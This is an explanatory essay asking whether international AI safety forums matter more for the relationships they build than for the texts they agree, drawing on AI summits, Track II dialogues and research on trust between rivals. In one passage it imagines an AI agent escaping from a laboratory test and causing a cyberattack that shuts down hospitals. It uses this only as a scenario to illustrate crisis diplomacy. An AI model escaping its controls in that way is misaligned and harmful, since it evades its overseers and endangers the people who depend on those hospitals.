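# Do AI safety forums matter more for the relationships they build than for the texts they agree?

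## The forums and the claim about them

An AI safety forum is a meeting or series of meetings at which people from different governments, companies or research institutions try to coordinate on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Scientists from rival countries also meet in private, and AI companies give government testers access to new models before release. Most of these meetings end with a written document. The participants also get to know each other, and some participants and observers think this matters at least as much as the documents. The stronger form of this view is that forums matter mainly for the relationships and that the published declarations count for little.

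### Three kinds of forum

Diplomats call talks between officials who speak for their governments Track I. An AI summit is Track I with company executives added. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a recent one on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch government's published version of the resulting declaration, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc, writing the day after the meeting, counted six countries and ten companies. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, and the developers among them also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. They went less far on incident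 reporting, recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

These commitments are published and voluntary, and no law enforces them. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

A summit can also leave behind a lasting institution. The nations at Bletchley Park mandated a recurring scientific report on AI risks, and the series is still running. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

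In unofficial Track II talks, nobody represents a government. Participants may have close professional contacts in their governments, but everyone understands them to be speaking in a personal capacity, as Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) explain in *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers. Track 1.5 talks also include some officials, who attend unofficially. Guest and colleagues recommend a norm like the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. People can then try out an idea without committing anyone to it, but nobody present can promise anything on a state's behalf.

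The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, are a current Track II series. Four scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. All four were at the fifth meeting, in London, which Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes. Over three days the participants drafted and signed a statement calling on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities as a common threat. There is some traffic between meetings too. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the organising body, the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to Tsinghua for talks with Yao and others. (Heide is also the third author of the handbook.)

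The remaining kind of forum is the working exchange between AI companies and governments. In the United States, the companies' main civilian counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates advanced models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June 2026 an executive order added a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Such exchanges produce written agreements and procedures and, presumably, technical staff on both sides who have worked through the same problems. Those staff may not be the ones who matter later, because the order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. Tanner and colleagues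 find it unclear whether the new access will connect to CAISI's evaluations.

Meetings can also leave a channel, a way to reach the other side quickly. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September 2026. The two countries agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. As the headline suggests, two governments can want a channel while trusting each other very little, so setting one up does not automatically count as building a relationship.

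In this report, an agreed text is any document that participants adopt together, from a non-binding declaration to a contract or treaty. A tie is a working relationship between particular people on different sides that outlasts the meeting where it began. Two delegates who exchange cards in Paris but never write to each other do not have a tie.

### What the proponents actually claim

The clearest early statement of the claim came a week after the Bletchley Park summit, in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, called the relationships and trust built before and during the summit "arguably just as consequential as the commitments unveiled". Diplomats, executives and researchers had mixed there with digital ministers, many of them in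 newly created posts, and many of the attendees were meeting for the first time.

This is a weaker claim than the one people tend to remember. Cuéllar wrote that the relationships were "arguably" as important as the commitments, not more important. In the same article, Cuéllar highly praised the summit's commitment on testing models before release, the new safety institutes and the scientific report. The claim also came too early to be a finding, because nobody could know within a week whether the new acquaintances would last. Cuéllar treated them as a start, writing that the next two summits would be critical to strengthening them. Carnegie was also an interested party, since its staff had helped the UK with parts of the summit. But it had pressed for a testing commitment, an AI institute and an expert panel, so Cuéllar had as much reason to talk up the documents and institutions as the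 conversations.

Other people who value the meetings above the declarations do so for different benefits. Guest and colleagues explain most directly how relationships are supposed to help. Participants who trust each other talk more productively, and afterwards they may be better able to coordinate on getting safety measures adopted. Yet the handbook also advises organisers to consider publishing a readout. A public document could create common knowledge that experts in both the US and China are worried, which might keep each side from skipping safety measures for fear that the other will not reciprocate. Private friendships cannot do this, because most of the people who need to know about the shared worry are not at the meeting.

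In February 2026 the London institute Chatham House expected useful conversations at the New Delhi summit but no meaningful agreement on governance. Its *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues for putting effort into smaller expert and regional gatherings because these can create "trust in mechanisms and process". Someone can have that trust in a procedure without knowing anyone who runs it. An earlier Chatham House comment, *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), argues that exchanges between scientists can take some of the politics out of the subject and build a shared understanding of it, but that their worth will depend on how their findings get into concrete policymaking.

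Forums can also provide intelligence, in the broad sense. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials favour talks with Beijing for the insight they offer into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government could learn all this from a counterpart it distrusts and never meets again. So evidence that a declaration achieved nothing doesn't show that relationships mattered, because the meeting may have been worth holding for what people found out.

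### Three readings of "mainly"

The claim that "forums matter mainly for relationships" can be about the past, meaning that most of the good forums have done so far came through the relationships they built. Cuéllar's remark is a claim of this kind, though it came very early.

The claim can also be about what would be lost without the relationships or the texts. On this reading, the outcome would be worse if the same people had signed the document but remained strangers than if they had become close but signed nothing. The measure is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the tie or without the text.

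The claim can also be advice that whoever organises the next meeting should spend any extra time or money on ties rather than drafting. Chatham House's 2026 comment is advice, although mostly about the size of meetings. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, plans to work on both ties and texts. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it promises to strengthen ties through regular calls among its partners before the 2027 summit in Switzerland, and to follow up on the texts by tracking progress on commitments from past summits.

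People confuse these readings, which can lead to bad advice. If the summits so far have introduced everyone who needed introducing, another dinner would add little, while a day spent agreeing what counts as a "serious incident" might add a lot. That could be so even if every good result up to now came from the dinners. Advice to "invest in ties" also leaves open whom an organiser should invite. Guest and colleagues point out that a high turnover of participants produces more relationships, while inviting the same people again produces stronger ones.

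### Four premises

All three readings draw on the same factual premises, and each of these could fail without the others:

1. Forums create ties that would not otherwise exist.
2. The ties last, and through them ideas or trust pass from the people in the room to those who decide policy. (This passage is called transfer.)
3. The ties change decisions, or people use them in a crisis.
4. Agreed texts do not do comparable work by themselves.

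Forums are more likely to introduce some guests than others to people they would not otherwise have met. A newly appointed digital minister and the head of an AI company might well never have met without a summit. Leading researchers in one field share conferences, journals and former students, so a dialogue between them may bring together people who would have met anyway.

The readily available evidence for the second is thinner than it looks. The research organisation FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements and Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the last two. Repeated signatures show that people keep coming back, but not that they stay in contact between meetings, though visits like the one to Tsinghua suggest some do. Access to power is also easy to document, but its significance is easily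 overstated. In July 2025 Shanghai's Party Secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other experts who were in the city for a conference. A photograph at the top of the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) proves that the meeting took place, but doesn't show whether Chen did anything differently afterwards. Guest and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a participant's institution acts against the views the participant expressed in the room, and colleagues from the other side, who had overestimated the participant's influence, feel misled.

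The claim depends mostly on the third premise. A relationship that lasts twenty years without changing a decision may be good for the two people in it, but it is not an argument for the forum. A separate literature examines what relationships between rivals can and cannot make people do, and most of its test cases come from the Cold War.

Proponents defend the fourth least. A text can reach people who were never in the room, and it stays in force, or at least on file, when the negotiators change jobs. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, credits the consensus statements from Track II meetings with having "informed" later official negotiations. "Informed" is a weak verb, since a negotiator can read a statement and change nothing, but ITU is still claiming that documents carried something from the meetings into the negotiations.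 Institutions are also hard to classify. The nations at Bletchley Park gave the scientific report its mandate, and scientists who were willing to work together produced it. Crediting the whole report to either "relationships" or "texts" therefore partly decides the question by how the report is classified.

### When "mainly" has no answer

The words "by themselves" in the fourth premise raise another difficulty, which would remain even if we knew every fact. Suppose a safeguard requires AI companies to report serious incidents to foreign governments within a day, and whether a government adopts it depends only on whether its officials have ties abroad and whether there is an agreed text. Here are two made-up sets of chances that a government adopts it.

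| | Chance of adoption, case A | Chance of adoption, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ties nor text | 10% | 10% |
| Ties only | 20% | 40% |
| Text only | 20% | 15% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In case A, ties and text together raise the chance from 10% to 60%, a gain of 50 points. Removing either one lowers the chance to 20%, a loss of 40 points. Someone who favours relationships can therefore say that 40 of the 50 points depend on ties, and someone who favours texts can say the same about the text. Both are right about what would be lost, but their shares add up to 80 points because 30 points of the gain appear only when ties and text are both present, and each side counts those 30.

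The Shapley value, a rule from the mathematics of cooperation, is one way to divide the credit without double counting. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each factor the average of what it contributes. In case A, the ties add 10 points if they come first (from 10% to 20%) and 40 if they come second (from 20% to 60%), for an average of 25. The sums for the text are identical, so it gets 25 too. Any other rule that uses only these four numbers must also give the two equal credit, because swapping the labels "ties" and "text" leaves the numbers unchanged.

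In Case B, ties add 30 points if they come first and 45 if they come second, an average of 37.5. The text adds 5 or 20, an average of 12.5. Removing the ties would lose 45 points, and removing the text would lose 20. "Mainly relationships" is now true both of the credit for the past and of what would be lost, but it still does not follow as advice, because the best next step depends on what already exists. An organiser starting from nothing gains more from ties (30 points) than from a text (5). Where ties already exist, the text adds another 20 points, while more ties add nothing, because this simple model treats ties as either present or absent.

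The two cases differ only in the middle rows of the table, so a researcher trying to find out which one the world resembles needs examples of ties without a text and of a text without ties. Comparing successful forums, where people got to know each other and also signed something, with places where neither happened would show adoption rates of 10% and 60% in both cases. Examples of ties without a text could include talks that ended unsigned but whose participants stayed in touch, or governments that attend but do not sign. The United States at the Paris meeting is a candidate, though one video call barely counts as a tie. Examples of a text without ties include signatories who joined later without having attended, and signatories whose negotiators have all since left. The researcher would then count how many in each group adopted the same safeguard.

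A weakness of that comparison is that governments that refuse to sign are probably less inclined to adopt the safeguard in the first place. Ties without a text would then look ineffective even if the text itself made no difference.

It is also hard to vary one factor while holding the other fixed, because each helps produce the other. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, gives an example from December 2026. King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and negotiations on a document began afterward. Two months later, several leading developers signed ten principles, including Google, which had stayed out of the Paris declaration. If the principles would not exist without the gathering, then removing the relationships also removes the text, and the loss in case A is the full 50 points instead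 of 40. But drafting a text can also build relationships. Scientists at the IDAIS meetings spend a good part of their three days together drafting a joint statement, which may be partly how they get to know each other.

There are too few cases for a reliable statistical comparison. Distinguishing a true adoption rate of 20% from one of 40%, at conventional error rates, takes about 36 comparable cases in which people formed ties but agreed no text. The series that began at Bletchley Park had held only four summits by February 2026. So the evidence has to come mostly from tracing individual decisions through dated drafts, minutes, records of calls, and the testimony of the people who decided, preferably checked against someone with no stake in the forum's reputation. It is evidence for ties if an official called someone they had met at a dialogue and acted on the answer, and evidence for the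 text if a regulator who had met none of the drafters copied their wording into a rule.

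## What a relationship between rivals can do

An official who phones an acquaintance from a past dialogue may be relying on knowing whom to call, on skill at reading the other side, on trust in the person who answers, or on trust in that person's government. People call each of these a "relationship", but a forum can produce one without another.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down several British hospitals, and a British official suspects that an AI agent has escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory. The official calls a counterpart at a Chinese ministry, using a number from a summit two years ago. The counterpart says, "We are looking into this." An official who has only the number cannot tell whether that is a promise or a polite refusal, but one who has dealt with the ministry for years may recognise a refusal without trusting the counterpart. Even an official who is certain that the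 counterpart never lies may doubt the answer, because the laboratory may have told the ministry nothing.

India and Pakistan provided a real example in 1999. In February the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus across the border to Lahore for a friendly summit with Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. By May the two countries were fighting near Kargil in Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had occupied mountain posts on India's side of the dividing line. Sharif later said the army had kept the plan from him, but the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, insisted that Sharif had known. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee could have judged him correctly and still been badly wrong about what Pakistan would do.

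### What contact can change

At the least, people who meet can learn what the other side fears, what it means by its terms, and who defers to whom. Marcus Holmes goes further in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), arguing that leaders who meet in person can judge each other's intentions better because people partly simulate in their own brains what they see someone else doing. Neuroscientists dispute how much of human understanding this explains, and the research on lie detection is discouraging. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies with more than 24,000 judges in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Diplomats do have longer to observe each other than most of those judges had, and they can check later what they heard. Even so, Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing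 he had met "a man who could be relied upon".

Contact can also change what people believe about the problem. The standard account is political scientist Peter Haas's 1992 work on epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence about it, and a policy they want. Leaders who face a problem they don't understand turn to experts. If the experts in several countries already agree, their governments get similar advice and may end up with compatible policies. In an earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments did more to clean up where marine scientists and their allies had established themselves in the administration.

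This mechanism needs little trust between states. The experts have to take each other seriously, but each government only has to trust its own experts. The network can also start within one country. Emanuel Adler, writing alongside Haas, described how American strategists developed the idea of nuclear arms control among themselves, won over officials in Washington, and only then spread it to the Soviet Union. Guest and colleagues had this literature in mind when they wrote their handbook on AI dialogues. They expect meetings of technical experts to help participants converge on safety measures and press for them at home. But leaders also choose their advisers, which is a problem for the theory. If a government promotes the experts who favour a policy it already wanted, their agreement will look like the cause of the policy when it is closer to a result of the government's existing preference.

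People can change their minds about cooperating with a rival without coming to like it. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's RAND study of unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, found that participants could come to see more value in cooperating with a neighbour while still thinking poorly of it. Some left with a worse opinion of the other side than before. That is a failure if the aim was friendship, but those participants may have been right to conclude that the other side was hostile.

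Dialogues can also give governments policy ideas. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests and military exercises, and Kaye reports that participants in unofficial forums discussed such measures before the two governments adopted them. Ideas from Track II talks also influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. This is good evidence that dialogues can contribute to official policy, but weaker evidence that governments needed them to develop it. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches, so Indian and Pakistani officials had a model to copy. In both the Indian-Pakistani and Israeli-Jordanian cases, the relationships had their effect by helping to produce a text.

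The last benefit is that participants may later gain influence. A Pakistani general who had taken part in several dialogues, and had written a book in favour of cooperative security, was ambassador to the United States when Kaye wrote. Because organisers cannot know which participants will rise like this, Kaye advises them to consider a wide range of people, including some who are hostile to the process at first. An organiser who judges a dialogue by what its participants can deliver this year will tend to leave such people out.

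### Reassurance, and why talk is cheap

Sceptics reply that governments act on their interests, and that a friendship between two scientists does not change what a government stands to gain by racing ahead. They also argue that other governments learn nothing from a promise of restraint, because a government that plans to cheat has as much reason to make one as a government that plans to keep its word.

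In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, talk can inform a listener when the two sides' interests overlap, and it becomes less informative as those interests diverge. Two governments that both want an emergency call to get through have no reason to lie about which number to ring, but a government that hopes to break a limit in secret has a strong reason to lie about its plans. The objection that talk is cheap therefore hardly applies to knowing whom to call, and it applies most strongly to trust in a government.

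Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, accepts most of what the sceptics say and still finds work for trust to do. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants, namely the probability that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Some invented numbers show how this works. States A and B must each decide whether to restrain a dangerous line of AI research or to race. A's payoffs are:

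| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

If B restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

B may be one of two types. A trustworthy B has the same payoffs as A and likes mutual restraint best. An untrustworthy B gets 5 from racing while A restrains itself, so it does better by racing whatever A does. Suppose A thinks the two types are equally likely. Suppose also, for now, that A expects a trustworthy B to restrain itself. A then expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even if B is trustworthy and both would have preferred mutual restraint.

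If B's president gives a speech promising restraint, A's belief that B is trustworthy stays at 50%, because both types would give that speech. B could instead suspend its most important training run for three months, which trustworthy types do 90% of the time and untrustworthy types 30% of the time. Out of 100 possible Bs, half of each type, 45 trustworthy ones and 15 untrustworthy ones would suspend the run. If B suspends it, A's belief therefore rises to 45 out of 60, or 75%. Restraint is then worth 3 to A and racing 2.75.

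A's best choice changed even though its payoffs did not. The sceptics are right that A acts on its interests, but which choice serves those interests depends on what A believes about B. Kydd's model also gives enthusiasts a reason for caution, because a forum does harm if it makes A more trusting of an untrustworthy B. A should be as ready to lower its belief that B is trustworthy as to raise it. Of the 40 possible Bs that refuse to suspend the run, only 5 are trustworthy, so a refusal should lower that belief to 12.5%.

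Kydd interprets the end of the Cold War this way. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to attack western Europe would have been reluctant to do that.

Personal relationships matter because a state has to judge for itself how likely a trustworthy or an untrustworthy rival would be to act as it did. Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders interpret a rival's gestures according to what they already think of the rival, and that a bond formed in person can change the interpretation. Suppose A's analysts suspect a trick and put the chance that an untrustworthy B would suspend its training run at 70% instead of 30%. The same suspension then raises A's belief only to 56%, and A keeps racing. American reactions to Gorbachev fit this pattern.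 By June 1988 Ronald Reagan had met him at four summits and said in Moscow that the phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. Brent Scowcroft, the next president's national security adviser, said on television in January 1989, weeks after Gorbachev had announced the troop cuts, that the Cold War was not over. But Reagan may have sought the meetings because he was already inclined to believe Gorbachev, in which case the bond explains less than it seems to.

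Trust also has to be mutual, because even a trustworthy B will restrain itself only if it trusts A. If A is 75% sure that B is trustworthy, and 80% sure that a trustworthy B would trust A, the chance that B restrains itself is only 60%. That is below the threshold, so A should still race. A gesture by one side cannot fix this. Repeated meetings might, because each side can find out how the other interpreted its last move.

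Repetition can also make up for low initial trust. If A begins with only a 20% belief that B is trustworthy, one suspended training run raises this to 43%. A second raises it to 69%, just over the threshold, provided that the second is fresh evidence. It may not be, because an untrustworthy state that has made one sacrifice to win A's confidence has a reason to make another to keep it. If trustworthy and untrustworthy states would both always follow the first suspension with a second, A learns nothing from the second.

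Repeated contact makes a signal harder to fake only if each round tests something new. Annual dinners test almost nothing, because trustworthy and untrustworthy states both attend them. It helps if every round requires B to give up something that an untrustworthy state would badly want to keep, or if A can compare what it heard last year with what has happened since. It also helps if A's people talk separately to many people on B's side, who would all have to tell the same false story. A patient state can still behave well in ten small matters in order to win one big one.

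Trusting a person completely may do little to build trust in that person's government. Suppose A knows that B's chief scientist never lies, and the scientist says that B will show restraint. If B does plan to show restraint, the scientist will say so 90% of the time. If B secretly plans to race, its leaders may well have hidden the plan from the scientist, who will sincerely say the same thing 80% of the time. If A was 50% confident that B would show restraint, the scientist's statement raises that to only 53%. A's officials might learn more from someone less candid who is closer to the decision.

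### After the participants go home

For a dialogue to influence policy, its effects on participants must last after they return home and then reach the people who decide policy. The most direct tests of whether these effects last have studied ordinary citizens. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) compared people who had attended a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, during the country's long ethnic conflict, with two control groups who had not. A year after the workshop, the participants showed more empathy for members of the other ethnic group and gave more money when asked to help poor children from that group.

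The donations make this more convincing than a questionnaire alone, since people had to give up money. The difference also remained a year after only four days of conversation. However, people who go to peace workshops may be more sympathetic to begin with, and comparing them with people who did not go rules this out only if both groups were equally inclined to go. Neither empathy nor a donation is a change in policy. A later report for the United States Institute of Peace did use random assignment in Sri Lanka, along with interviews. USIP's researchers concluded that reconciliation work there may do little to prevent mass atrocities in the short run, though it may help create the conditions for reducing the risk over time.

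The wider evidence is also mixed. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023) reviews research on dialogue in violent conflicts between identity groups. It finds that empathy and trust usually increase among participants, but that studies disagree on whether the change lasts. Some found that it reversed once people returned home, especially if the conflict continued. Field experiments on contact between groups tend to find that it reduces prejudice, but *Has intergroup contact delivered* (Lowe, 2025) points to signs that researchers have tuned their analyses to get significant results and left disappointing ones unpublished. It is reasonable to expect a real effect that is smaller than the published average. It is unclear how far any of this applies to scientists and officials, who meet as professionals and often already know each other's work.

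The Harvard social psychologist Herbert Kelman was centrally concerned with transfer to decision-makers. From the 1980s through the 1990s, he brought together people close to Israeli decision-makers and to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), as Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) recount in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*. In these problem-solving workshops, a facilitator has participants explain how each side sees the conflict and what it fears, then analyse the causes together, and only then look for solutions both sides could live with. They don't try to negotiate a deal. Kelman wanted participants who had influence at home but were still free to think aloud. He also worried that a workshop could succeed too well, because participants who go home sounding like the enemy lose the standing that made them worth inviting. He therefore thought a coalition between the two sides should remain a little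 uneasy.

Kelman later argued that these and similar meetings helped prepare the way for the Oslo accord of 1993. He said they had produced ideas, trained future negotiators, and persuaded each side that it had someone to talk to. He was assessing his own work, but the claim is plausible. The Oslo talks themselves began as unofficial, Norwegian-sponsored meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the PLO. But transfer can succeed without leading to peace. By 2000 the final negotiations had failed and a second Palestinian uprising had begun.

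The political scientist Esra Çuhadar has made the most careful comparisons. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) follows four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives, some on water and some on Jerusalem. All four relied mainly on recruiting influential people. They contributed more to the process of negotiation, through what the negotiators had learned, than to its outcome. A contribution made it into the outcome in only one instance, when the organisers had carried out their plan for transfer well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. Organisers control the first of those conditions but have little control over the other two.

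Lopsided transfer was a barrier in Çuhadar's cases. If the people and ideas from a workshop reach only one of the two negotiating teams, that team arrives with proposals the other has never considered. The same could happen if the Chinese participants in an AI dialogue brief their ministries while the Western ones go back to their universities. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in AI dialogues to have closer links to their government, on average, than the Americans have to theirs. They add that this may limit what the Chinese participants can say.

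That limit is an example of what Herman Kraft, a scholar of Track II in Southeast Asia, calls the autonomy dilemma. Participants who are close to officials have influence and inside knowledge, but they find it harder to think critically about official policy. Fisher and colleagues therefore doubt that closer ties to officials are always better. They point to other ways for ideas to reach governments, especially through mediators. In the Israeli-Palestinian case, American officials who were mediating brought some of the insights from workshops into the official talks. An idea can thus reach a government through a third country even if no participant has influence with a minister.

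Kaye places the weak point slightly elsewhere, in the spread of ideas beyond the participants. In her scheme, a dialogue first changes how a small elite thinks, then the ideas spread to parliaments, the press and civic groups, and finally governments adjust their policy. The first stage went well. Some 750 people, roughly 200 of them from the military, took part in about 100 events on the Middle East during the 1990s, and many picked up a common vocabulary for arms control. But the ideas largely failed to spread beyond that circle in the Middle East, where publicly favouring cooperation with Israel could be dangerous. Ideas spread further in South Asia, where the public was more open to reconciliation. Kaye concludes that dialogues rarely change policy dramatically and that any influence is likely to take a long time.

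Transfer also depends on official talks that can take up the results. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, studied the wars in Yemen and Syria through 31 interviews and workshops with 25 more people, all of them participants, organisers or donors. Transfer had largely failed in both countries, and the overall obstacle was that the official talks had stalled. "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product," as one participant on Syria put it. Unofficial channels may therefore be hardest to set up when people need them most, a problem Kaye also noticed. The obvious response is to build them in calmer years, but it is harder then to persuade anyone to pay.

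### Why nobody knows the average effect

De Vries and Maoz, in *Tracking for peace*, observe that researchers have rarely examined how the many Israeli-Palestinian meetings affected political reality. Practitioners have also made this effect hard to study. Çuhadar and Dayton compiled an inventory of 79 Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and interviewed 19 people involved in such work. They found that organisers did little strategic planning for transfer, the spread of a project's effects beyond its participants, and shared unvalidated beliefs about when it happens.

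The main problem, which better records would not solve, is that dialogues tend to happen when relations allow them. In an invented set of 100 pairs of rivals, 50 have improving relations and 50 have worsening ones. Dialogues take place in 40 of the improving pairs and 10 of the worsening ones. If 60% of improving pairs and 10% of worsening pairs reach an agreement, and dialogue makes no difference, agreements will follow in 25 of the 50 pairs that held a dialogue (24 improving, 1 worsening) and in 10 of the 50 that did not (6 improving, 4 worsening). Dialogue will seem to have raised the agreement rate from 20% to 50%.

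The inventory by Çuhadar and Dayton suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Projects meant to produce proposals for the negotiators fell from 28 in the years between the Oslo accord and the uprising to 9 in the shorter period that followed. There were 14 projects meant mainly to build relationships in each period. A simple comparison would therefore make the projects that draft proposals look better than they are, because organisers run more of them while an agreement still seems possible. The bias can also run the other way. Donors pay for dialogues in wars like those in Yemen and Syria because the situation is so bad, so a dialogue that fails there may still have been a good one.

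Tracing individual decisions avoids some of this, but it depends on the memories and candour of organisers and participants, who have an interest in success stories. When Paffenholz and Hashem asked for examples of transfer, they got some that lacked detail, and several interviewees doubted that anyone could measure it. Confidentiality also makes transfer harder to trace. Under the Chatham House Rule, an adviser can pass an idea from a dialogue to a minister, who can adopt it without leaving any record of where it came from. The absence of documented transfer is therefore weak evidence that none took place, although it hardly counts in a dialogue's favour.

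Averages might also be the wrong measure. Suppose that 99 dialogues out of 100 achieve nothing and one helps to prevent a war. Someone who evaluates 20 of them at random will miss the important one four times out of five and report that dialogues are useless. A funder could sensibly ignore that report and pay for all 100. But this argument could excuse any programme's failures, because the next dialogue might always be the one that succeeds. It is worth acting on only if at least one large success can be credibly attributed to a dialogue. The best-known candidate is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, in which scientists from the Pugwash conferences may have played a part. People remember that case because the treaty happened, so even strong evidence of the scientists' influence would not show how many dialogues a funder should expect to pay for before another success.

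## What an agreed text can do

Indian and Pakistani officers warn each other of missile tests under a written agreement between their governments. They may never have met anyone from the unofficial forums where the idea came up. People can follow even a legally weak document without knowing those who developed it. Its legal strength mostly affects who can complain about a breach and what happens next.

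### From a chair's summary to a treaty

Roughly in order from weakest to strongest, the main kinds of text are these:

| Text | Who can invoke it | What usually happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary (the host's own account of a meeting) | Hardly anyone, because only the host has adopted it | Nothing, and participants can say the host got it wrong |
| Declaration (a statement all signatories adopt) | Other signatories, and critics at home | Embarrassment, and awkward questions at the next meeting |
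| Voluntary commitment | Journalists, customers, staff, other signatories | Bad publicity, or occasionally a regulator's complaint that the promise misled consumers |
| Memorandum of understanding (who will do what, usually without legal force) | The bodies that signed it | A complaint to senior officials, or an end to cooperation |
| Contract | The parties, in a national court | Damages, termination or an order to perform |
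| Treaty | The states that joined it | Protest, suspension or retaliation, and a court ruling only if both states accept the court |

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is a declaration in this sense, and the promises AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 are voluntary commitments.

A contract can bind more tightly in practice than a treaty. A company that breaks a contract with a government may be forced to defend itself in a national court, but a state usually has to consent before an international court can hear a case against it. According to political scientist Beth Simmons, the International Court of Justice decided only about one dispute between states a year during the Cold War. A treaty may also give its members no way to find out who is cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectors.

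Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, any written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty, whatever its title. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never thought he was signing a binding agreement, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes were one.

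Governments that want to avoid such surprises can state an agreement's legal status in its text. In August 1975, at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), 35 states from both sides of the Cold War signed the *Helsinki Final Act* (CSCE, 1975), an agreement on security, trade and human rights. They stated in it that, unlike a treaty, it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations. *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (Bond, 2025) notes that the CSCE's members call the commitments "politically binding".

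### The work of an unenforceable text

Suppose ten governments would each make their AI companies report serious incidents to other countries, provided that the other nine did so too. If an envoy visited each government in secret and all ten said yes, none would know what the others had answered. If all ten sign a statement together, each knows that the others have agreed, and that the others know it has agreed too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. It helps governments that hold back only for fear of acting alone, but it does little to expose a government that hopes to cheat, because that government can easily sign too.

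A text can also set a definition or a threshold. Under the Final Act, states had to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Nobody then had to argue about whether an exercise was "major", although a state could avoid announcing one by keeping it to 24,000 troops. Vague wording makes a limit easier to stretch. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required certain radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union built the next one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

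A text can give officials a mandate and a budget. The states at Helsinki agreed to hold a follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977, set a date for the preparatory meeting, and settled how to share the costs. A diplomat who wanted staff to work on human rights could now point to a deadline. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave American and Soviet naval officers a reason to meet every year.

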